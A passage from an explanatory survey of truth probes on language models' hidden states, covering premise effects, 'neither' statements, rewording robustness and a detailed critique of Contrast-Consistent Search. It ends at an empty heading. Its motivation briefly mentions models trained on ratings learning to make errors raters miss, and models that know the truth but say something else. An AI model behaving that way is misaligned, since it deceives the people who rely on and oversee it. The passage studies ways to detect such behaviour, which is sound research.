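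Schouten and colleagues turned such failures into error scores. They divide each error by the *premise effect*, the change that the affirmed premise causes. Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.50 alone and 0.90 after the affirmed premise, for a premise effect of 0.40. If an unrelated premise raises the score to 0.70, the error is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. They count premises that push the score in the wrong direction separately, and compute four consistency errors:

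- **Random letters** and **unrelated premise**: the change caused by a premise that should have no effect.
- **Face value**: how far a negated premise pushes the score the same way as the affirmed one. A model that accepts what the text states should have no such error.
- **Own judgment**: the difference between the scores after the affirmed and the negated premise. A model that relies on its own view of the premise, whatever the text claims, should show no difference.

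The last two errors sum to at least 1 for any hypothesis. If the negated premise gives 0.60 in the example, the face-value error is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 and the own-judgment error is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

| Material and model | Premises in probe's training | Random letters | Unrelated premise | Face value | Own judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science, 7B | no | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
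| Science, 7B | yes | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Science, 13B | no | 1.80 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 1.34 |
| Science, 13B | yes | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Pictures, 7B | no | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Pictures, 7B | yes | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Pictures, 13B | no | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Pictures, 13B | yes | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

An error of 1 in the "random letters" column means gibberish changed the score as much as the real premise did. For science questions, training the probe on examples with premises halved this error in the 7B model and cut it by 70% in the 13B model, but the error stayed above 0.5 in both. The larger model was not consistently better.

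In three of the four rows for pictures, the own-judgment error is low and the face-value error is high. A low own-judgment error can arise when the model gives little weight to the word "incorrect". The combination of low and high errors would normally suggest that the model relies on its own judgment of the premise, but that can't be the explanation here because there is no picture to judge.

The choice of layer affects consistency more than accuracy. On pictures, moving the Llama 2 13B probe from layer 17 to layer 14 lowered its accuracy only from 98% to 97%, while the random-letters error fell from 0.52 to 0.37. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premise, and so no stage at which the model evaluates the hypothesis on its own before taking the context into account. In the later layers of another model, OLMo 7B, the post-trained version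 distinguished more sharply between affirmed and negated premises than the base version did. The researchers suggest that post-training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

### Moving the premise along the truth direction

The premise and the hypothesis could each have a position along a truth direction without the model using the premise's position to work out the hypothesis's. To test for a causal link, Schouten and colleagues used the intervention method from *The Geometry of Truth* to change the premise's hidden states in Llama 2 13B, then measured the effect on the hypothesis. They shifted the hidden states at the word "correct" and the period after it toward "false" in layers 8 to 14, by the distance between the average true and the average false statement.

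Scores fell for supported hypotheses and rose for contradicted ones, as expected if the model now treated the premise as less true. The largest change was about 10 percentage points. Adding an affirmed premise raises a supported hypothesis's score in this model by about 20 to 40 points, depending on the probe, so the shift undid between a quarter and a half of that effect. The researchers conclude that a premise influences the hypothesis partly through the truth direction. The direction from logistic regression had a smaller effect than the one from subtracting averages, although logistic regression was the more accurate probe. The direction that best separates true from false is therefore not necessarily the one the model relies on most.

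### Whose belief the probe reads

The picture examples make it hard to call a probe's score the model's own belief. A score of 0.9 for "The children are wet" can't reflect a belief about real children, because these children exist only in the text. It is closer to a judgment that the children are wet if the description is right. People reading a novel make such judgments without believing that the events happened.

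When the premise is left out, the probe's score for a sentence doesn't depend on it, but even a lone sentence is text that some writer might have asserted. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that probes may pick up commonly held beliefs instead of the model's own, and consider their results useful whoever the beliefs belong to.

Bao and colleagues trained probes only on simple facts, then applied them to answers based on a passage in the prompt and to summaries of news articles. The probes generally separated supported answers from unsupported ones. The same direction therefore seems to respond both to truth and to support from the text. However, these passages are mostly factual, so supported answers are usually also true. If a passage were false, a high score for an answer that follows from it would show that the probe was tracking support from the text.

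Bao and colleagues also put five answered questions before a test question. The probes did almost as well when three of the answers were wrong as when all five were right. This result might be reconciled with the large effects of irrelevant premises, because a context that raised the scores of right and wrong answers equally would leave the AUROC unchanged but would change the errors that Schouten and colleagues measured.

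*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that truth probe scores shifted in models trained to play a role, and examines whether the probe was only detecting the historical era associated with the role. The probe's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.06 with the direction for the era, and removing the era direction from the hidden states did not eliminate the shift in either Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.3 70B. The shift was smaller when measured with a probe taken from the original model. The researchers conclude that the training changed what the models represent as true, although removing a single direction does not rule out every influence of topic. If they are right, a score may describe the character a model is playing, so comparing scores across several roles would be a useful check before attributing a belief to the model.

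### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes have only two possible verdicts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that this is a mistake, and reject three common assumptions:

- **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line.** A model may have too little information to support either a statement or its negation.
- **Human labels match what the model has learned.** "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau may have no verdict on it.
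- **The last token carries the verdict.** The information may be clearest where the sentence settles its own truth, for example at "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".

They built a third category of statements from invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and a probe called sAwMIL that can report "neither". Training it takes three steps:

1. Treat each statement as a bag of tokens and fit a classifier that looks for the few tokens that distinguish, say, true statements from all others.
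2. Keep only the highest-scoring tokens as positive examples, provided that they fall in the part of the sentence that settles its truth.
3. Train a linear classifier on individual tokens with these new labels.

The researchers repeat this for "true", "false" and "neither" and combine the three classifiers' outputs into probabilities. Conformal prediction then uses held-out data to turn the scores into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains several labels, the classification is uncertain.

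In 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-way probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even though the researchers had modified the probes to answer "neither" when the evidence was unclear. TTPD, the method that handles negation well, had the same problem. sAwMIL did better, especially when trained on one subject and tested on another.

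They also tested whether each direction affects what a model writes. After "The city of Riga is in", they pushed the hidden state along the direction and compared the change in the log probability of the right continuation with the change for a random continuation of the same length. Dividing the difference between these changes by the unexplained variation gave an effect of 0.439 for sAwMIL, 0.411 for TTPD and 0.155 for the direction obtained by subtracting averages. TTPD's direction therefore influences the model nearly as much as sAwMIL's, even though TTPD misclassifies the invented statements.

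The claim that truth and falsehood are not opposites has weaker support. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that sAwMIL's directions for "true" and "false" have an effective rank of 1.93. A rank of 1 would mean that both directions lie on one line, and a rank of 2 would mean that they are fully independent. But each direction separates one category from the other two combined, which can make the directions diverge even when true and false statements lie on a line.

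For example, if the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average "neither" statement at (0, 2), then the midpoint of "false" and "neither" is (−0.5, 1). The direction for "true" is therefore (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, −1). By the same calculation, the direction for "false" is (−1.5, −1). Their cosine similarity is about −0.38, whereas exact opposites would have a similarity of −1. The result is good evidence that models encode "neither" separately, but it doesn't show that truth and falsehood need separate directions.

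The invented statements can also be read in two ways, with different implications for negation consistency. If Staakess is a real but unfamiliar city, either the statement or its negation is true, and a model with no information about the city can score both at 0.5. If no such city exists, the statement resembles "The king of France is bald", so both scores may rightly be low, and a sum below 1 need not be an error. Researchers therefore need to decide which case applies before they count violations.

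### Changing which statements count as true

A probe's boundary also depends on which statements the researcher labels true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They trained a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with some of the "neither" statements relabeled as true. The model's hidden states stayed the same, so any change in the boundary came from the new labels.

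The study compared statements containing invented names with statements about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". The table gives the share of true statements whose classification changed. The original version of the study covered 16 models, and a later version covers 21.

| Subject | Invented, 16 models | Fictional, 16 models | Invented, 21 models | Fictional, 21 models |
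| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 4.8% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% | 8.6% | 5.9% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 12.3% |

In the original study, relabeling statements with invented words as true turned the boundary by close to 90 degrees in some models. Dies and colleagues attribute the effect to unfamiliarity. The invented statements lie close to true ones in the space of hidden states, so labeling them true forces the boundary to move. Fictional statements form a separate group. For cities, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fictional ones.

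The later figures weaken this account considerably. The difference between invented and fictional statements disappears for cities and is small for word definitions. The later version also reports that when random vectors were labeled as true, a mass-mean probe stopped classifying 73% of the true word definitions as true, compared with 4% for sAwMIL. The hidden states of the true statements were the same for both probes, so a moving boundary may reflect the probe more than how firmly the model represents truth.

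### Rewording and conversation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether true and false statements stay separable when the wording changes. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have"). They retrained the probes on each altered version, so a poor result can't be due to a probe having seen only the original wording, as it could in the tests of negation described earlier.

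The researchers estimated how unusual each version was for the model by its perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROCs were at least 0.96 on the original simple statements and fell as perplexity rose. The pattern held across ten models and four datasets. The decline was steepest on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and remained when they kept only questions the model answered correctly. Larger models were no more robust, and possibly less so.

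Haller and colleagues conclude that the representation of truth depends on resemblance to the training data. Part of the decline has a simpler explanation, because heavy typos can make a name unreadable and machine translation can introduce mistakes. Yoda's word order also puts a different part of the sentence at the last token, where the probe is applied. Each AUROC compares statements within only one version, so the experiment doesn't measure paraphrase invariance.

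Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true or false statements into short conversations in which an assistant tells the truth or a falsehood. In two models with 8 billion parameters, probes trained on plain statements worked well when the falsehood came at the end of the conversation. Both these probes and probes trained on short conversations did poorly when a little small talk followed the falsehood.

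These probes probably transfer poorly from short to long conversations because they read only the last token, and information about whether an earlier sentence was true is of little use to the model by the end of some small talk. To bring that information back, the researchers ended every conversation with the same request to consider whether it contained a lie. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations but slightly worsened it between some of the short formats. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from ending every text the same way.

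Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also subtracted the average hidden state for each format and topic before training and testing. This isolates the truth direction from shifts that affect a whole format, but it requires many conversations of the same kind. A probe applied to a single new conversation has no such average to subtract and would need another way to set its threshold.

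## Finding a probe from consistency alone

Most probes described so far were trained on statements labeled true or false. Burns and colleagues wanted a method for questions nobody can label. They argue that common ways of training a language model don't reward truth itself. A model trained to imitate human writing learns to repeat human misconceptions, and a model trained to earn high ratings can learn to make errors the raters miss. Making models more capable probably won't solve this, because the problem comes from the training goal.

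Burns and colleagues set out to answer yes/no questions from a model's hidden states without using labels or the model's own answers. This can work only if the model evaluates whether a text is true and encodes the result in a way that a probe trained on labels could have found. They say it isn't clear when models do this.

This method trains the probe using negation consistency instead of labels. The two texts of a contrast pair share their topic and style but have opposite truth values. Burns and colleagues assume that few features besides truth are opposite in the two texts, so a probe that gives opposite scores on every contrast pair is probably detecting truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* casts doubt on this assumption by proving that arbitrary features can satisfy the same requirement.

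### From contrast pairs to a probe

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) has six steps:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, with one text ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the hidden state at the last token of each. The model itself stays unchanged.
3. Average the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and subtract this average from each of them. Do the same for the "No" texts. Call the results h⁺ and h⁻.
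4. Score each result with a linear probe, p⁺ = σ(θ·h⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(θ·h⁻ + b).
5. Adjust θ and b until a loss, averaged over all pairs, is as small as possible. Burns and colleagues did this from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss.
6. To answer a question, average the two estimates that the answer is "Yes", which are p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Answer "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

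The third step is meant to stop the probe from detecting the last word instead of truth. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would be perfectly consistent, but it wouldn't distinguish true answers from false ones.

Subtracting the averages removes the effect of the last word without weakening the truth signal only if "Yes" is the right answer about half the time. Suppose a "Yes" text has the hidden state m + Y + tG and a "No" text has m − Y + tG, where m is common to all the texts, Y encodes the last word, G is the truth direction, and t is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. With balanced answers, the "Yes" texts average m + Y, so subtraction leaves just tG. But if "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions, the "Yes" texts average m + Y + 0.8G. Subtraction then leaves the true "Yes" texts at 0.2G and the false ones at −1.8G, and by the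 same calculation it leaves the false "No" texts at −0.2G. So in nine pairs out of ten, the true and false texts are only 0.4G apart instead of 2G. If "Yes" is always right, subtraction removes the truth signal entirely.

Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets using the true labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail without this balance, and questions whether the method is truly unsupervised. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) varied the share of correct solutions in a training set of grade-school math problems. When all the solutions were correct, CCS did much worse than on a balanced set, as the calculation predicts. When all were incorrect, it did as well or better, which the calculation can't explain.

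### What the loss rewards

The loss for one pair is the sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left(p^+ + p^- - 1\right)^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+,\, p^-)^2$$

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
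| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each term has a trivial solution that the other penalizes. A probe can make the consistency term zero by scoring everything 0.5, or the confidence term almost zero by making b very negative, so that everything scores close to 0. Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, but it is closer to the law of non-contradiction, because it is zero whenever at least one of the two texts scores 0, even if both do.

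Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 don't add up to 1, but they have a lower loss than the consistent pair 0.6 and 0.4. For consistent pairs, the loss is the square of the smaller score, so it falls as the two scores move toward 0 and 1. This is the wrong incentive for a measure of belief, because a model with no information about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even should score both answers 0.5. That pair has the highest loss of any consistent pair.

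The scores therefore aren't degrees of belief, and they can be badly misleading. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, applied CCS to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that produces the answer. On one set of yes/no questions, the probe on the encoder gave much more confident scores than the probe on the decoder, whose scores clustered around 0.5. But the encoder probe was right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

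Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods of this kind give less confident scores on questions without a definite answer. They mixed solutions to math problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give the solutions extreme scores and the political claims intermediate ones. CCS and the other methods that use no labels for the task spread their scores almost as widely on the political claims as on the math. Some of these methods don't use the CCS loss, so that loss can't be the only cause of the wide spread.

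### Which side means "true"

The loss also doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same loss as 0.1 and 0.9. If a probe is perfectly consistent, reversing the signs of θ and b swaps the two scores in every pair. A probe that answers 95% of questions correctly can therefore have the same loss as one that answers 95% wrongly.

More contrast pairs don't help find the probe's sign (which side means "true"), because negation simply swaps truth and falsehood. Burns and colleagues propose using conjunctions instead, since joining a true statement and a false one with "and" always gives a false statement. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Spain" on opposite sides. Whichever side means "true", one statement must be true and the other false, so "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" must be false. The side where the probe puts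 the conjunction is then the "false" side. Joining the two statements with "or" gives a second check, because the result must be true.

The proposal needs a probe that handles "and" correctly without having been trained on it. The averaging probe described earlier would place the conjunction of a true and a false statement halfway between true and false, so it would not classify the conjunction as either. A probe that depended only on the last half of a sentence would classify the same conjunction differently depending on the order of the two statements.

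Burns and colleagues offered this only as a possibility. In their experiments, they used each test set's labels to compute accuracy under both assignments and reported the higher figure. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does the same for CCS, and Canavan and colleagues choose the sign with the higher AUROC. This choice uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it can raise the results a lot. If half of a set of probes are 75% accurate and the other half are 25% accurate, their average accuracy is 50%. Choosing the better sign for each probe raises the average to 75%.

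### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering review sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. They compared CCS with each model's own answers, after adjusting the threshold between the two possible answers so that the model gave each one half the time. They used a logistic regression probe trained with labels as an upper bound. The table also includes the top principal component, a simpler method that uses no labels, which is explained below.

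| Model | Own answers, calibrated | CCS | Top principal component | Labeled probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 65.3% | 90.5% |

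CCS beat the models' own answers by 4 points on average, excluding T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. With T5 excluded as well, the gain is less than 2 points. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers.

These models are small and old by current standards, and the result mattered mainly because it showed that the approach could work. CCS looks weaker in recent comparisons. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that CCS reached 67% on grade-school math and 63% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while a newer method that also uses no labels reached 77% and 91%. The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two signs.

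The 2022 probes did detect something that carries over between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. The probes also recovered information that the model's output lacked. Burns and colleagues tested a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks. They put the label in the middle of a review prompt, so nothing in the model's training would make its output at the last token useful. Its outputs gave 71.6% accuracy, and CCS reached 93.7%.

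They also tried to make the models give false answers by starting the prompt with questions and absurd answers, such as that Americans live for 10 years on average and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on its encoder rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This result may not show that the model knows the truth and says something else. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may come from the unusual format rather than the falsehoods. With the false-answer prefix, UnifiedQA's most likely outputs for film reviews shifted from "positive" and "negative" to irrelevant words, including many numbers. They take this as some evidence that the model was imitating the false answers, but a model confused about what kind of answer to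 give would behave the same way. CCS was also robust only on the encoder; on the decoder, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### Right answers from inconsistent scores

One figure in the original paper shows a probe's scores clustered near 0 and 1, which the loss encourages, but those scores are for the questions used in training. Fabien Roger repeated the measurement on new questions in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023). The probe often gave the "Yes" and "No" texts both high scores or both low scores.

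Roger compared the trained probe's loss with that of a probe that gives every text the same score p. The constant probe's loss is p² + (2p − 1)², which is smallest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. On some datasets, the trained probe's loss on new questions was higher than 0.2, which is worse than giving every text a score of 0.4.

Its answers were still mostly right, and Fry and colleagues explain how this is possible. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, which happens exactly when

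$$\theta \cdot (h^+ - h^-) > 0.$$

The answer depends only on the difference between the two hidden states. Scores of 0.99 and 0.95 give the answer "Yes", just as 0.99 and 0.05 do, although only the second pair is close to consistent. A CCS probe's accuracy therefore shows that it usually ranks the right answer above the wrong one, but not that its scores for new questions satisfy negation consistency.

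Burns replied in the comments on Roger's post that accuracy matters more than the loss. Since the method needs no labels, users can also include the questions they care about in the training data. This is a fair defense of CCS as a way of sorting a given set of questions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use a trained probe on new text.

### Which part does the work

CCS is named for its consistency term, but a simpler method without that term does about as well. It finds the top principal component of the differences h⁺ − h⁻, the direction along which they vary most, and answers each question by the sign of the difference's projection onto that direction. In Burns and colleagues' comparison, this method averaged 70.1% accuracy and CCS averaged 71.2%. Fry and colleagues, using a different selection of models and datasets, got 73% for it and 71% for CCS. They conclude that the contrast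 pairs drive the success of CCS and that the exact loss isn't essential.

The two methods are more alike than they look. Let a and b be the positions of a pair's two texts along some direction. For each direction, the simpler method measures the average of

$$(a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab.$$

The squared difference between the two texts' values, (a − b)², expands to a² + b² − 2ab. The terms a² and b² grow as the values move away from zero, which resembles confidence, and −2ab is positive when the values have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A pair at 2 and −2 contributes 16 to the average, a pair at 0.1 and −0.1 contributes 0.04, and a pair at 2 and 2 contributes nothing. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) credits Belrose and colleagues with this decomposition. The simpler method gets good results, but it still relies on negation, because each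 pair consists of texts that give opposite answers, and any method that works with their differences uses that information.

The simpler method fails when truth isn't the largest difference within the pairs. Schouten and Bloem tested both methods on Llama 2 7B. At the token containing the answer, the top principal component was within a point of CCS on seven of nine datasets. At the period after it, it was close to guessing on three datasets where CCS did very well:

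| Dataset | CCS | Top principal component | Best of the top five components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 94% (fourth) |
| Cities | 98% | 51% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 92% (second) |

On these datasets, truth was still prominent, but something else varied more. The CCS loss found the truth direction anyway, so it contributes something beyond the contrast pairs.

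Schouten and Bloem also trained probes on each term of the loss alone, starting from 30 random initial settings. These are the average accuracies:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

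The consistency term is less important than the confidence term. Unlike the original, the modified confidence term rewards scores near 1 as well as scores near 0. The modified probe also has no bias term b, so it can't push every score toward 0 as the original could.

If the confidence term only prevented the probe from scoring everything 0.5, other ways of preventing this should work equally well. Schouten and Bloem instead fixed the length of θ and removed the directions in which the training data doesn't vary. With both changes, the consistency term alone still reached only 58% to 74%.

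They attribute this to the many directions along which hidden states barely vary. A probe along any of these directions scores every text close to 0.5, so the two scores in a pair add up to about 1 regardless of the texts' content. The confidence term steers the probe toward directions with a lot of variation, which often include truth in contrast pairs. Consistency is therefore informative only if the scores differ enough between texts for a violation to be possible.

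### Random probes as a baseline

If truth is a large part of the difference within pairs, even a random direction should separate the answers to some extent. Roger tested this with untrained random probes, which were right about 75% of the time on average on some easy datasets. The evaluation method raised this accuracy because it also gave each random probe the more accurate of its two signs.

A probe that gave random, independent answers to 400 questions would average only about 52% accuracy, even if we chose the sign that scored higher. The random probes did much better because their errors aren't independent. When the differences h⁺ − h⁻ lie mostly along one line, nearly every direction sorts them into the same two groups, and the sign determines which group is labeled true.

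CCS should therefore be judged against random probes rather than against a score of 50%. In Fry and colleagues' experiments, random probes averaged 64% accuracy, CCS 71% and labeled probes 87%. CCS closes 31% of the gap between random and labeled probes, whereas measuring from 50% would put that figure at 57%. Burns replied to Roger that an improvement from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. That is true of the easy datasets, but the improvement in Fry and colleagues' averages is much smaller.

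To test whether CCS finds one particular direction, Roger also trained a series of probes, each required to have a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Even the twentieth was only slightly less accurate than the first. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% after the first direction was ruled out.

When Roger removed a different direction, the one between the average activations for true texts and for false texts, both CCS and labeled probes fell to about 50% accuracy. That direction therefore contained all the information a linear probe could use. CCS doesn't find it, so removing the direction CCS does find is a poor way to test whether a model uses truth.

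Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features, and that it may be hard to tell which corresponds to the model's beliefs. Burns disagreed, arguing that two well-separated groups of points can be divided in many ways. For example, if all true texts were at (1, 1, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, −1), a probe could separate them perfectly using any one of the three coordinates. The three possible probes would be at right angles but would give the same answer to every question. Comparing the twenty probes' answers question by question would show whether they differ only in direction.

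## Why consistency does not single out truth

CCS can find truth only if few other properties satisfy negation consistency, but every yes-or-no property of a question has a corresponding probe that satisfies it perfectly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* and found in experiments that CCS often picks out a property other than truth.

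### A perfect score for any property

Let h be any property that a question either has (h = 1) or lacks (h = 0), such as starting with the letter W. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" text of each pair the score h and the "No" text the score 1 − h. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left(h + (1-h) - 1\right)^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0.$$

The second term is zero because one of the two scores is always 0. Since the loss can't be negative, no probe does better. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives

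$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[h + 1 - (1-h)\right] = h.$$

The probe therefore answers "Yes" to exactly those questions that start with W. (A real probe's scores never quite reach 0 or 1, so its loss can only come very close to zero.)

For N questions, there are 2^N ways to choose which ones have the property, and each gives a perfectly consistent set of scores. For 100 questions, the number of ways has 31 digits. Only one of these choices matches the right answers.

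The second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. Suppose a probe gives a pair the scores 0.9 and 0.2, which amounts to the answer "Yes". Subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which amounts to "No". The sum was 0.1 too high and is now 0.1 too low, so the consistency term stays the same. The original confidence term changes because it rewards only scores near 0. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that also rewards scores near 1, and it stays the same. With this version, the answers to any set of questions can be reversed without changing the loss, so for any probe and any list of answers, some probe has the same loss and gives those answers.

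### How much a linear probe narrows the choice

Farquhar and colleagues concede that their theorems show only that such probes exist. CCS uses a linear probe, which may be unable to express a given property, and even if a linear probe can express it, training may not find that probe. How much the restriction to linear probes helps depends on the number of questions.

With few questions, consistency hardly helps to single out truth. A hidden state in Llama 2 13B has 5,120 entries, and 1,000 contrast pairs provide only 2,000 hidden states. Unless these states are related in some special way, a linear probe can sort the pairs into almost any pattern, including one based on coin flips. It can't give every question the same answer, because CCS subtracts the averages first. A probe that fits an arbitrary pattern will fail on new questions, which may be one reason Fabien Roger found much less consistent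 scores on new questions than on the training questions.

With many questions, the restriction is strong. Suppose hidden states have two entries and there are 100 questions. As the probe's direction turns through a full circle, its answer to each question changes twice, so it can produce at most 200 of the 2^100 possible lists of answers. A linear probe that stays consistent on far more questions than the hidden state has entries must be using something the model encodes. Such a probe could be tracking "starts with W" instead of truth only if the model encodes that property in a form the probe can read.

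According to Farquhar and colleagues, the encoded property that the training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and there is no robust argument that it will be truth.

### Random words

To see what CCS finds in practice, they tested it on three models: T5 with 11 billion parameters, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They also tested the top principal component and k-means, which sorts the differences between paired hidden states into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the probe with the lowest loss.

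In the first experiment, a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", was added to the end of both texts in each contrast pair. All three methods had predicted the sentiment of film reviews well in Chinchilla, but adding the word lowered their accuracy to about 50%. The top principal component and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

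This is puzzling at first. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both texts of a pair the same score, which violates negation consistency. To satisfy it, the probe must combine the word with the label before it:

| End of the text | Score from detecting "Banana" | Score from combining word and label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
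| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the first theorem's probe, with "ends in Banana" as the property h. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove this combination, because half of the "positive" texts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed".

The combination is an exclusive-or. Truth in this format is also an exclusive-or, because a text is true when its label matches the review. A commenter makes this point about CCS in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Removing all such combinations from the hidden states would therefore also remove truth.

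It is less clear how often models encode combinations of unrelated properties. Another commenter there tested a different model and found that probes for two such properties were over 90% accurate, but a probe for their exclusive-or reached at most 75%. That figure is weak evidence that the model encodes the exclusive-or, because a probe that only detects whether at least one property is present would also be right in three of the four cases.

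In Chinchilla, the top principal component and k-means still classified texts accurately by topic despite the extra words, while CCS found either the topic or the extra word, depending on its starting point. The instruction-tuned T5 was also less affected, although some of its CCS probes still found the extra word. Keeping the probe with the lowest loss would not reliably solve this, because a probe for either property can have a loss near zero.

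### Alice's opinion

The second experiment used opinions, which are more common in real datasets than stray words like "Banana". The prompt said that Alice was an expert on film reviews and that everyone always copies her answers. Each review was followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and the text ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the sentiment of the review. A single mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and the original T5, while the researchers repeated it several times for the instruction-tuned T5.

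The probes may not have represented Alice at all. As Farquhar and colleagues note, a probe that detects whether the two labels in the text match would give the same result. The prompt also makes this error more likely, because if everyone copies Alice, the speaker who says "I think it is positive" should agree with her, whatever the review is like. Even so, a user who wanted to know about the review would get the wrong answer, and the loss would not reveal the error.

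In the third experiment, Alice's opinion had to be inferred from examples in the prompt. The task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about, and half of the texts were about companies. In the examples, Alice opposes capitalism and gives the wrong answer whenever the right one is "company". In Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave the same wrong answers as Alice on texts about companies, while CCS did well on other topics. The top principal component and k-means mostly gave the right topic, and the instruction-tuned T5 was accurate throughout.

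This result is less clearly a failure. The final line of each text has the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'", and the prompt makes clear that she will avoid saying "company". A probe that predicts her answer may therefore be correctly classifying that line as true or false. Both the topic of the text and what Alice will say about it are consistent under negation, and the loss doesn't determine which one the probe learns.

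### Changes in wording and newer models

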